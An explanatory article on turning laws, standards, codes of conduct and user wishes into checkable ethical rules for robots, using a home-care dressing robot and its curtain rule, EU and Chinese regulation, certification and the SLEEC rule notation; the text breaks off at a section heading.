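# Context-dependent codes of conduct and regulations as specifications for robot ethics

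## What does it mean to use codes and regulations as a robot's ethical specification?

Robot ethics, as an engineering field, studies how to build machines that act acceptably towards people. One approach starts from rules that people already live by, such as the laws, professional codes, technical standards and house rules that apply in care homes, in factories and on roads. Engineers can make these rules precise and use them as the robot's ethical specification, a set of requirements it must meet just as it must meet a limit on its weight or speed. Because the rules differ between places, countries and moments, the robot also has to determine which of them apply.

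A robot that helps a frail person dress at home should open the curtains when asked, because the home and the decision are the person's. If the person is still naked, though, opening the curtains would expose them to the street, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. If this refusal causes severe distress, that is itself a harm, and one could reasonably judge that it outweighs the loss of privacy. In that case, the robot opens the curtains.

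No single fixed instruction gets all three cases right. "Do what the user asks" exposes an undressed person. "Never open the curtains while dressing someone" protects privacy but leaves a panicking person in a closed room. "Respect the user's dignity" is compatible with either act, so it gives the robot no guidance. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises international ethics frameworks in general because they name privacy, well-being and autonomy but offer little help in applying them to a particular machine.

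The robot needs an instruction with its exceptions attached, such as "open the curtains, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed." Each "unless" clause is a defeater, which *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a "hedge clause". There may well be more exceptions. For example, at night with the lights off, nobody outside can see in, so the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user without any loss of privacy.

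### Norms, codes and specifications

A norm is a rule about what someone must, must not or may do, whether its force is legal, professional or social. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) adds that something is a norm, rather than a habit, only if enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in the coffee is only a habit. In preliminary research reported in the same paper, people stated what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they gave were specific to the scene. If that figure is roughly right, most of what a robot has to know about good conduct depends on the setting.

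Norms come as obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and logicians can define all three from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme (deontic logic being the logic of obligation and permission). Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", and ¬ for "not". Then:

- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds, that is, when it is obligatory that *p* not happen;
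- *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds, that is, when there is no obligation to avoid it.

Let *p* be "the robot opens the curtains". While the user is undressed and calm, O¬*p* holds, so opening them is forbidden. When the user is dressed and has expressed no wish either way, neither O*p* nor O¬*p* holds, so the robot may open them or not. "It is necessary that *p*" implies that *p* is true, but "it is obligatory that *p*" does not, because obligations can go unmet. This matters in engineering because writing a rule down for a robot does not guarantee that the robot will obey it.

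A code of conduct is a written set of norms for a profession, organisation or activity, usually without the force of law; England has one for adult social care workers. A regulation is a binding rule made by a legislature or public authority. A standard is a set of agreed requirements or guidance published by a standards body, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A specification is narrower than any of these. It states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. A standard can fall far short of this. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, maps the issues on which designers should make ethical decisions, but *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that it does not prescribe what those decisions should be.

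*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a context from a situation. A situation is one specific problem with its own time, place, people and circumstances, such as this user at this window at ten past eight this morning. A context is a class of similar situations in which the same rules apply, such as "the user is undressed" or "night-time in a care home". The paper's example is a smart home that controls the lights. People need to see in the evening but mostly do not at night, so switching the lights off in an occupied room is a nuisance in the evening and usually harmless at night. A situation can belong to several contexts at once. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the situation belongs to two contexts whose rules favour opposite actions.

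Contexts make the approach manageable. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, but a care home has a limited number of contexts, and its staff can name most of them. Recognising a context is harder than naming it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists several things that can make up a context, including the room, the time of day, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role. It recommends starting robots in restricted settings, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, where a few reliable clues are enough to identify the context.

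### Whom the rule addresses

"Rules for robots" can mean rules for the engineer, the operator, or the robot itself. Rules for the engineer concern how to design the machine, such as assessing its risks and building it to collect no more personal data than the task requires. Rules for the operator, meaning the care home or company that puts the robot to work, include training the staff and telling residents what the machine records. Rules for the robot concern its own conduct, such as asking before it calls a human helper and keeping the curtains closed while the user is undressed.

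Only rules about the robot's conduct can be used directly in a specification of its behaviour. Nobody can check a robot's behaviour against "carry out a risk assessment", for example, because the robot does not carry out risk assessments. Rules for engineers and operators must first be translated into rules about the robot's conduct, which requires choices that the original text leaves open.

The dressing robot, for example, has to detect distress, and it may do so by analysing the user's face or voice. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, generally requires whoever deploys an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. Because this duty falls on the operator, a care home could meet it by telling residents about the system when they move in, without changing the robot's behaviour. If the home delegates the job to the robot instead, somebody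 must write a new rule, such as that the robot tells each person about the system when they first meet, before switching it on. Whoever writes the rule must decide its trigger, wording and timing. A duty that concerns design can require no behavioural rule at all. If an engineer protects privacy by fitting an infrared motion sensor instead of a camera, the robot needs no rule about when to stop filming.

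Many useful norms, such as professional codes for carers and traffic law for drivers, are written for humans. When a robot takes over the task, these norms carry over more directly than most because they already concern conduct. But they assume a reader with training and common sense. Charisi and colleagues observe that society often requires people to pass an examination on the relevant regulations before trusting them with a responsible job, and ask what could serve the same purpose when no human is directly in control.

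Who writes a rule is a separate matter from whom it addresses. Charisi and colleagues expect a robot's ethical requirements to come from regulators, from designers who go beyond the legal minimum, and from users with their own preferences. All three can write rules about the robot's conduct, for example when a user wants more privacy than the law guarantees.

### The alternatives

The best-known alternative to codes and regulations is a short list of universal rules. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from his fiction, require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey orders unless this would lead to harm, and to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. The laws are the same in a bedroom and on a motorway, and they do not specify whether exposing an undressed person to the neighbours counts as harm.

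Another option is to give the robot an ethical theory and have it compute the best action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe a "consequence engine" that does this. Before acting, the robot simulates each available action and scores the predicted result for everyone involved. In the simplest version, staying safe scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into a hole 10, so the robot avoids bumping into people except to stop someone from walking into the hole. Winfield's group tested the idea on small robots, some of which stood in for humans, and scored actions by a weighted sum of distances and dangers. When one "human" was at risk, the robot diverted it every time. With two at risk, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, partly because it did not always have time to reach them.

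That works as well as it does because the outcomes are physical and their ranking is uncontroversial. It is much less clear what number to put on being seen undressed, or how to weigh it against being upset. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, accept that the point of ethical reasoning might be, very abstractly, to maximise human well-being, but say this is "not a concept easily captured in a function". They add that simulation, which can predict a collision, is not effective at establishing risks to a person's free will and autonomy. The risk in the curtain case is of that kind.

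A robot might instead learn norms from examples. In GenEth, a system that Dennis and Fisher review, ethicists judge which of two actions is better in a series of sample cases, and the software extracts a general principle from their answers. For example, it might learn to prefer an action that is much better for privacy and only slightly worse for safety. Learning only by watching people is less reliable. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that people who comply with a prohibition typically leave nothing to observe, and that common behaviour may reflect only a common desire. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. Charisi and colleagues consider it hard to certify that a learning system meets any given requirement, though this is less of a problem for GenEth because its output is an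 explicit principle that people can read.

Written rules also have drawbacks. According to the same paper, they best suit limited domains whose contexts designers can predict, they can conflict, and someone has to spell out all the common sense they rely on. Their advantage is that a nurse, a lawyer or a resident's daughter can read a rule before the robot arrives and object to it. In the philosopher James Moor's classification, a robot that consults such rules when making decisions is an explicit ethical agent, meaning it reasons with an explicit representation of ethical concepts. Engineers can instead use the rules only at design time, to shape and test a robot that never consults them.

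### Checking the rules and checking the robot

The rules may be wrong, or the robot may fail to follow them. Validation checks whether the rules are the ones that users, regulators and others affected want. Verification checks whether the robot obeys the rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define it as "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements".

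They also describe a smart home that passed one test and failed the other. Its software applied the doctrine of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad effects. Among other conditions, the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, since lighting uses electricity. They then posed a fire in the dark, where people needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights being on counted as a bad effect serving as the means to a good one, so the software did not evacuate people.

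The software had applied the doctrine correctly. The fault was in what the developers had specified, and it was hard to spot because each line of the model looked like common sense. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval of a set of values is not enough, since many people would have approved this one. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, for instance that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. Codes and regulations carry the same risk, because each rule may be familiar and sensible and the combination may still do something nobody intended.

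In earlier work, Dennis, Fisher and others used Asimov's laws as a test code for a robot that intercepts people heading for danger. They checked every possible ranking of two or three candidate actions and proved that the robot would break the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher say that the proof did not establish whether Asimov's priorities were the ones stakeholders wanted.

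That proof uses model checking, an automatic search of every possible run of a system model for one that breaks a stated property. Testing tries only some of the runs, so it can miss a violation. If a model checker finds one, it can return that run, step by step, as a counterexample.

The property has to be in a formal language, often temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two basic ones are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". A rule for a household might be:

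□(*doorbell rings* → ◇ *someone answers*)

A rule might require that whenever the doorbell rings, someone eventually answers, either at that moment or later. A run in which the bell rings at noon and nobody ever comes breaks this rule. A run in which the bell never rings satisfies it, as does one in which somebody answers after a week. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so rules for robots often include a time limit.

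In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a home-care robot that finds its user on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree to the call. In one candidate design, the engineers had inadvertently let the robot prioritize finishing its current task. The checking tool found a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal. By the time the robot had abandoned the errand, obtained the user's agreement and placed the call, five one-minute ticks of the model's clock had passed. Calinescu and colleagues send such a design back to its engineers for revision.

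A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model it uses. When Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the robot-and-hole experiment for a model checker, they could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. For each of the two humans, they could prove only that whenever the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, the robot never came to believe that the person had fallen in. The proof is for a five-by-five grid, because the method needed a finite number of states to search and the original robots moved on a continuous floor.

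## Which rules apply to a robot, and where do they come from?

No single document contains all the rules that apply to the dressing robot, so someone has to collect them before anyone can check the robot. For a home-care robot intended for the European Union, Calinescu and colleagues list two sets of international principles, several families of technical standards, two EU laws and, as an example of national guidance, the work of three British bodies. The care home's policies and the user's wishes add to these.

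The layers range from general to local. Local rules tend to be more exact, and they can also have more legal force. For example, a resident's refusal to be washed is legally binding in many countries, while a United Nations recommendation on dignity is not. The requirement that people should know when they are dealing with a machine appears in several layers and is more exact in the more local ones.

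### International principles

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It gives governments non-binding guidance and mentions robots only briefly. It calls on governments to ensure that people can easily tell whether they are interacting with a living being or with an AI system that imitates one, and that they can refuse the interaction and ask for a human. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are also non-binding, but they address the organisations that build and run AI as well as governments. Like the Recommendation, they call for making people aware that they are interacting with AI.

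A manufacturer could claim to follow both documents by putting a sticker on the robot's back that identifies it as a machine. Neither document specifies when the person must learn this, or what the robot should do if the person has dementia and forgets. The principles take effect mostly when legislators borrow from them. For instance, the EU's legal definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

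### Binding law

Three EU laws matter most for a robot that moves among people. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed all three. These laws bind the people and organisations responsible for the robot.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Most people would see that a wheeled base with a metal arm is a machine, but they may not know that software is moving the arm and not a remote operator. A cautious manufacturer would therefore have the robot announce that it is controlled by AI.

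Another rule in the Act depends on the place. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The dressing robot may watch a resident's face for distress if the care home informs the resident, but the home could not use the same camera to infer its carers' moods. The Act's heavier duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, take effect later. The 2024 text set August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were late.

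The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It mainly addresses manufacturers, and most of it concerns hazards such as crushing, cutting and electric shock. It also covers machines that learn and act with some autonomy, and its requirements for them are about as close as European safety law comes to regulating a robot's social behaviour. Such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example by speech or gesture, and must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress that interacting with the machine may cause.

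The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For the dressing robot, this is normally the care home. The manufacturer may share responsibility if it uses the recordings to improve its software.

### Technical standards

Committees of engineers, companies and other interested parties write technical standards for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). In the EU, manufacturers have a strong reason to follow standards even where no law requires it. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that its product meets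 those requirements, which usually takes more work.

The robot's job determines which standard is relevant. ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part is for the robot's manufacturer, and its second is for the company that installs the robot for a particular use. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life. Its 2014 edition includes mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry a person, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020). The 2014 edition excludes medical devices. ISO's draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general.

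BSI revised BS 8611, its standard on the ethical design of robots, in 2023. Designers who follow it treat deception, over-reliance and loss of privacy as ethical hazards, and assess and reduce them much as they would physical hazards, such as trapped fingers. A robot that residents mistake for a person presents such an ethical hazard. But BS 8611 is only a guide, and BSI does not let anyone claim compliance with a guide.

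The safety standards are far more exact. An industrial robot that shares a space with people can, for example, keep a minimum distance from them. ISO published the calculation in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066, and took its content into ISO 10218 in 2025. In simplified form:

*S* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *m*

*S* is the minimum distance, and *v* is the person's approach speed, with a usual default of 1.6 metres per second. The robot travels *d*₁ towards the person during its reaction time *t*₁, and *d*₂ during its stopping time *t*₂. The margin *m* allows for sensor error and for a hand that reaches forward before the sensors detect it.

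Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, travels 0.1 metres in the 0.1 seconds it takes to react, and then travels another 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 1.09 metres. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, it falls to 0.69 metres. An engineer can measure or estimate every term and then test whether the robot keeps its distance, but no comparable formula exists for deception or loss of dignity.

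### Codes, house policies and the user's wishes

Professional regulators and trade bodies write codes of conduct, some of which are binding. A British nurse who seriously breaches the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code can lose the right to practise, but England's code for adult social care workers is voluntary. Both codes are written for human workers, and the threat of losing registration can't deter a robot. A care home that wants a robot to meet either code has to require this when buying and configuring the robot.

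Industry codes address manufacturers instead. In July 2026 two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on humanoid robots for emotional companionship. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), it came amid public attention to UBTech's new range of lifelike humanoids, which already had more than 13,000 pre-orders. UBTech responded to ethical concerns by saying that the robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". This statement describes how the company positions its product but does not specify what the robot should do when a lonely customer treats it as a partner anyway.

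The organisation that runs a site writes its house policy. A care home might ban filming in bathrooms, give stretchers priority in the lift, or require quiet after ten at night. Employment contracts bind staff to the policy, but a robot follows it only if someone configures it to. House policies are often easier than laws to turn into a specification because they refer to particular rooms and times.

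The user's wishes are the most local layer. They may be written in a care plan or expressed on the spot. Some are only preferences, such as wanting the blue cardigan, but others have legal force. An adult who is able to make the decision can generally refuse personal care, and anyone who has consented to the use of their data under the GDPR can withdraw that consent. The user can therefore legally stop things that every higher layer allows. However, a resident cannot consent to recording on behalf of the night nurse.

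### The same robot in four places

The example in the table below is a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera. The factory, hospital and home are in the EU. The pavement is in Japan, whose Road Traffic Act has allowed small remotely operated vehicles on pavements since April 2023. Such a vehicle carries goods or people and must be no more than 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, so this robot would have to be a delivery robot and might have to fold its arm.

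| | Factory | Hospital | Private home | Pavement (Japan's Road Traffic Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contact** | ISO 10218: the robot keeps a minimum distance, or keeps any contact within force and pressure limits for each part of the body | Touch may be part of the task; the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies if the robot has a medical purpose | Touch may be part of the task; ISO 13482 guides the manufacturer in making it safe | The robot gives way to pedestrians and has no sharp protrusions |
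| **Speed** | Depends on distance: the closer the person, the slower the robot | No general figure; the manufacturer's risk assessment and the hospital's policy set it | No general figure; the manufacturer's risk assessment sets it | At most 6 km/h |
| **Recording** | GDPR applies; the AI Act bans inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | GDPR applies, with stricter conditions for health data | GDPR exempts purely household recording by residents, but not a company's use of the data | No rule on cameras; data protection law applies separately |
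| **Consent** | Workers' consent is rarely a valid basis for recording them; the employer informs and trains them | The patient consents to care, with exceptions such as emergencies | The user agrees to care; a company may also need consent to use recordings | Pedestrians do not consent; the operator notifies the local authorities in advance |

Factories have the most detailed rules on movement, because engineers have decades of experience with industrial arms and can measure the injuries they cause. Japan's law has the simplest speed rule, a single limit of 6 km/h that is easy to check. But a robot that obeys one place's speed rule may behave badly in another. At 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, a robot would frighten frail patients on a hospital ward and probably endanger them.

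The role of consent varies even more between settings. Data protection authorities in the EU doubt that workers can freely refuse a request from their employer, so an employer usually needs another legal ground for recording them. In a hospital, touching a patient usually requires consent. On the pavement, nobody could ask every passer-by for consent, and the law protects them by requiring the robot to give way. "Obtain consent" is therefore a poor general rule for this robot, although it is nearly right for a hospital ward.

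The rules in the home column leave a gap for visitors. If residents use the robot's camera purely for their own household purposes, the GDPR does not apply to them, even when the camera films a visiting friend. The manufacturer, however, must comply if the robot sends it the same video. Visitors cannot tell which is happening, so treating them considerately would require a rule stricter than the law.

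### China's two documents of late 2026

In late 2026 two Chinese ministries issued documents on robot ethics within three days of each other, and the documents differ greatly in legal status. On 30 November the Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, written by a subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee. Gu (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reports that the guidelines are a reference for research institutions and researchers. They are therefore not binding in themselves, and they are addressed to the people who develop robots. They may gain some force through ethics review, which is among their requirements. Ten government departments had already issued a trial guideline on reviewing AI projects in April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*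 (2026).

On 2 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on nine mandatory standards, including this one, that have not yet been approved for drafting. The clauses reported in the press are therefore plans and not yet binding. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. Manufacturers commonly help write standards because they know what is feasible, but UBTech also has a commercial interest in how this one limits companionship.

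If MIIT completes the standard, it will have much more force than its European counterparts, because Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory national standard. But the standard would apply only to humanoids. According to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026), a draft MIIT guideline defines these as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. A robot with a wheeled base and one arm would probably fall outside that definition, even if it ran the same companionship software as a humanoid. The science ministry's guidelines, by contrast, cover intelligent robots of any shape.

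Several clauses in the two documents are concrete enough to test once someone fills in a few details. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists the main plans for the mandatory standard, and *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Wen, 2026) does the same for the guidelines.

- **Identifying itself as a machine.** The guidelines call for a conspicuous mark and forbid passing the robot off as human. The planned standard goes further and would have the robot indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. A tester could watch it through a whole session, but the drafters must still decide whether a small light is enough.
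- **Consent before intimate contact.** The planned standard would require the user to confirm such contact actively. A tester could tell the robot to embrace someone who has not confirmed, and fail the robot if it touches them.
- **An off switch for emotional mode.** The planned standard would require a one-touch control. A tester could press it and check that the robot stops simulating affection, provided that the standard lists the functions that belong to the mode.
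- **Human override.** The guidelines require a way for people to take over, and to pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing. A tester could try this in the middle of a task.

The consent clause is hard to apply to the dressing robot because dressing someone may involve intimate contact throughout. Requiring confirmation before every touch could make dressing impractically slow, while requiring it only once, on the day of delivery, would not protect the user. It seems reasonable to require one confirmation per dressing session, which the user can withdraw at any moment, but the drafters would have to decide that. They would also have to decide who confirms when the user has advanced dementia.

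Other clauses need much more interpretation before anyone can test them. The planned standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid robots to induce emotional dependence. A tester could measure hours of conversation per day, but three hours might be excessive for a child with friends next door and welcome to a bedridden widower. Dependence develops over months, and it is hard to tell whether the robot induced it or the person was simply lonely. The guidelines also warn developers against "improper inducement" of children, older people and people with disabilities, which could cover anything from making a sales pitch to encouraging someone to take their medicine.

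The guidelines also forbid developers to optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. To detect violations reliably, an auditor would have to inspect the developer's training objectives and business targets rather than just watch the robot, since people may grow attached to a robot that nobody optimised for attachment. The clause is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on "excessive" companionship, as long as the auditor can see those records.

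### How certification connects a document to a machine

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. Regulators rely on standards for guidance on how to show compliance. To sell the dressing robot in the EU, the manufacturer first states what the robot is for and who will use it. It then identifies the hazards, reduces them with the help of standards such as ISO 13482, tests the result and records the evidence in a technical file. Finally, it declares that the robot meets the law and attaches the CE mark, which the EU requires for products of this kind.

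For many machines the manufacturer does all this itself, which is not certification as Fisher and colleagues use the term. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess some riskier categories, including machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A robot that learns from experience when to stop its arm would probably need an outside assessment, while one with a fixed force limit might not, even if its conversation software raises more ethical questions.

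The risk assessment also assumes a particular use, so it may no longer be adequate if the care home lends the robot to a hospital. Liu (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, reports that under the Chinese guidelines, developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change in where the robot works. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines, told Liu that a misjudgement in software can sometimes be rolled back, but the same misjudgement in a robot may lead to an irreversible physical act.

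Fisher and colleagues propose certifying a robot that makes its own decisions by dividing it into three layers and certifying each with suitable methods. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as stopping the arm when it meets resistance. Engineers already have standards and physical tests for this. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as keeping the curtains closed while the user is undressed, and engineers can verify it with model checking. The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when the rules conflict. Before anyone can certify that layer, a regulator has to decide which principles the robot should use and how to rank them.

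Splitting the system this way lets an examiner look at the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a car exceeds the speed limit either because it has a false belief about the limit or because it judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident. An observer could not tell the two cases apart, but in the first the car's information needs correcting, while in the second its principles are in question. The dressing robot could likewise open the curtains on an undressed user because its camera failed, or because it judged that the user's distress outweighed privacy.

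The framework works best when the robot has separate layers. Zhou and Zhang report that humanoids are spreading into homes and care with the help of large AI models. If one model turns camera images directly into movements, an examiner will have no rules layer to inspect. The manufacturer could add a separate component that checks the model's proposed actions against explicit rules, but the examiner would then certify that component and would still know little about the model.

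In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that most standards had little, if anything, to offer on autonomy. Since then, the EU has passed the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which both deal with it explicitly. Fisher and colleagues also wrote that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools could check, but this is now possible for some individual rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which software monitored the distance between a human worker and a robot that moved overhead on a gantry. The researchers derived the monitor's constraints from standards for collaborative robots, so it checked the same kind of rule as the distance formula above.

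That rule was a favourable case because it was already about quantities a robot can measure. Success in simulation also may not carry over to hardware. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris and tested them in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. The report concludes that the problem of assuring autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

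Progress has also been uneven across the three layers. A certifier can test the dressing robot's force limits against a published standard, but no published standard contains a rule about when to open the curtains. The care home, the manufacturer and the people who will live with the robot have to write that rule themselves.

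## How are principles and laws turned into rules a robot can follow?

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe a method for writing such rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, with the curtain rule as their main example. They call the results SLEEC rules, because the norms behind them may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. The people who write the rules should include users, carers, lawyers and ethicists, as well as the engineers who know what the machine can do. Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and set aside many questions about whether a real developer could carry it out.

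### From a principle to a rule

The group needs to know what the robot can sense and do, because it cannot follow a rule about something it cannot detect. The robot in the example helps a person at home by dressing them and, as a human carer would, monitoring their well-being at the same time. Its cameras track the person's posture and limbs, and a smartwatch detects falls. The robot can listen, speak and take commands on a touch screen. It can also call a remote support team by voice or video, and control the lights and curtains through the home's automation system.

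The group also lists the relevant principles. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping faith with others, not harming them and treating them justly. They add principles from law, professional codes and AI guidelines. For the dressing robot, they select beneficence (doing the user good), non-maleficence (doing the user no harm), autonomy and privacy. Like Ross, they do not rank these principles in advance, so the group has to decide which matters more whenever two conflict.

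A robot cannot sense autonomy directly, so the group looks for a proxy, an observable stand-in for the principle. It uses the user's assent and instructions as proxies for autonomy because the robot can hear both. Non-maleficence is divided into physical and psychological well-being, and privacy into visual privacy, which concerns who can see the user, and informational privacy, which concerns who obtains the user's data.

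A proxy is always narrower than the principle it stands for. A user may say yes only because they are tired of being asked, and the robot will still record it as assent. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit, saying that a set of rules about privacy makes certain features of privacy practical and need not capture everything that respecting privacy involves.

Next, the group links the proxies to the robot's capabilities by asking how each capability could serve or damage each principle. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the robot take instructions, while control of the curtains affects visual privacy. Calling the support team can help a distressed user, but on a video call a stranger might see the user undressed, so the robot can also make voice-only calls. Sometimes the group finds that the robot lacks a capability it needs, and the engineers have to add it.

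Each link suggests a default rule, such as these three from the paper:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it should inform the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot should call support using video.

The group then looks for defeaters by asking whom each default could harm. For the curtain rule, this produces the exception for undressed users. Because an exception can cause new harm, the group must then examine the longer rule in the same way, which produces the exception for highly distressed users. Townsend and colleagues record how each exception affects the principles. The first helps privacy and gives the user an explanation, but it reduces autonomy and harms psychological health. The second restores autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy. A resident's family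 could use this record to see the trade-offs and object to them.

Laws enter the process in the same way. For example, a lawyer in the group can point out the duty to disclose emotion recognition, and the group adds a rule that the robot informs the user. Other laws are harder to convert. For data protection, the paper offers the rule "Collect only minimum personal information", which is hardly more exact than the law itself. It doesn't specify what event triggers it or how much information is the minimum.

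The method shows where the group must make a judgement, but it cannot guarantee that the judgement will be good. Another rule in the paper requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above. That exception fails if a tall building stands across the street. Under a further rule, the robot chooses clothing by the user's cultural preference and gender unless the user advises otherwise, so a user who cannot speak up is dressed according to the default assumptions.

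Townsend and colleagues do not expect any list of exceptions to a rule to be complete, because somebody could always think of another. They suggest stopping when more work would no longer increase confidence in the rule. Calinescu and colleagues still list formal criteria for stopping among the field's open problems.

### The SLEEC notation

The rules at this stage are in English, which is often ambiguous. In the original curtain rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it will not. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that the first "tells" means "asks" and the second means "says". These meanings must have separate terms in a program, even though a person hardly notices the difference.

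Calinescu and colleagues use a small formal language for SLEEC rules. A rule in it has this shape:

```
when Trigger and guard then Response within time limit
    unless guard then Response
```

The trigger is an event, something that happens at a particular moment, such as a request or a fall. A guard is a condition that the robot checks when the event occurs. The guard refers to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user is dressed. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter. According to *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a measure can be true or false, a number, or a level on a scale.

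The first guard, the time limits and the "unless" lines are all optional. If an "unless" line has no response of its own, the rule requires nothing when that line applies. A rule from Calinescu and colleagues' home-care robot reads:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

The curtain rule, with a time limit of one minute added, could look like this:

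```
when CurtainsRequested then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
    unless (not userDressed) then RefuseAndExplain within 1 minute
    unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
```

RefuseAndExplain stands for keeping the curtains closed and explaining why. The table shows what the rule requires in every case. Its last row covers four combinations because the rule requires nothing when nobody has made a request.

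| User asks? | Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and explain |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Either | Either | Nothing |

Once rules are in this form and everyone agrees on what "unless" means, software can search a whole set of them for conflicts.

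### What "unless" means

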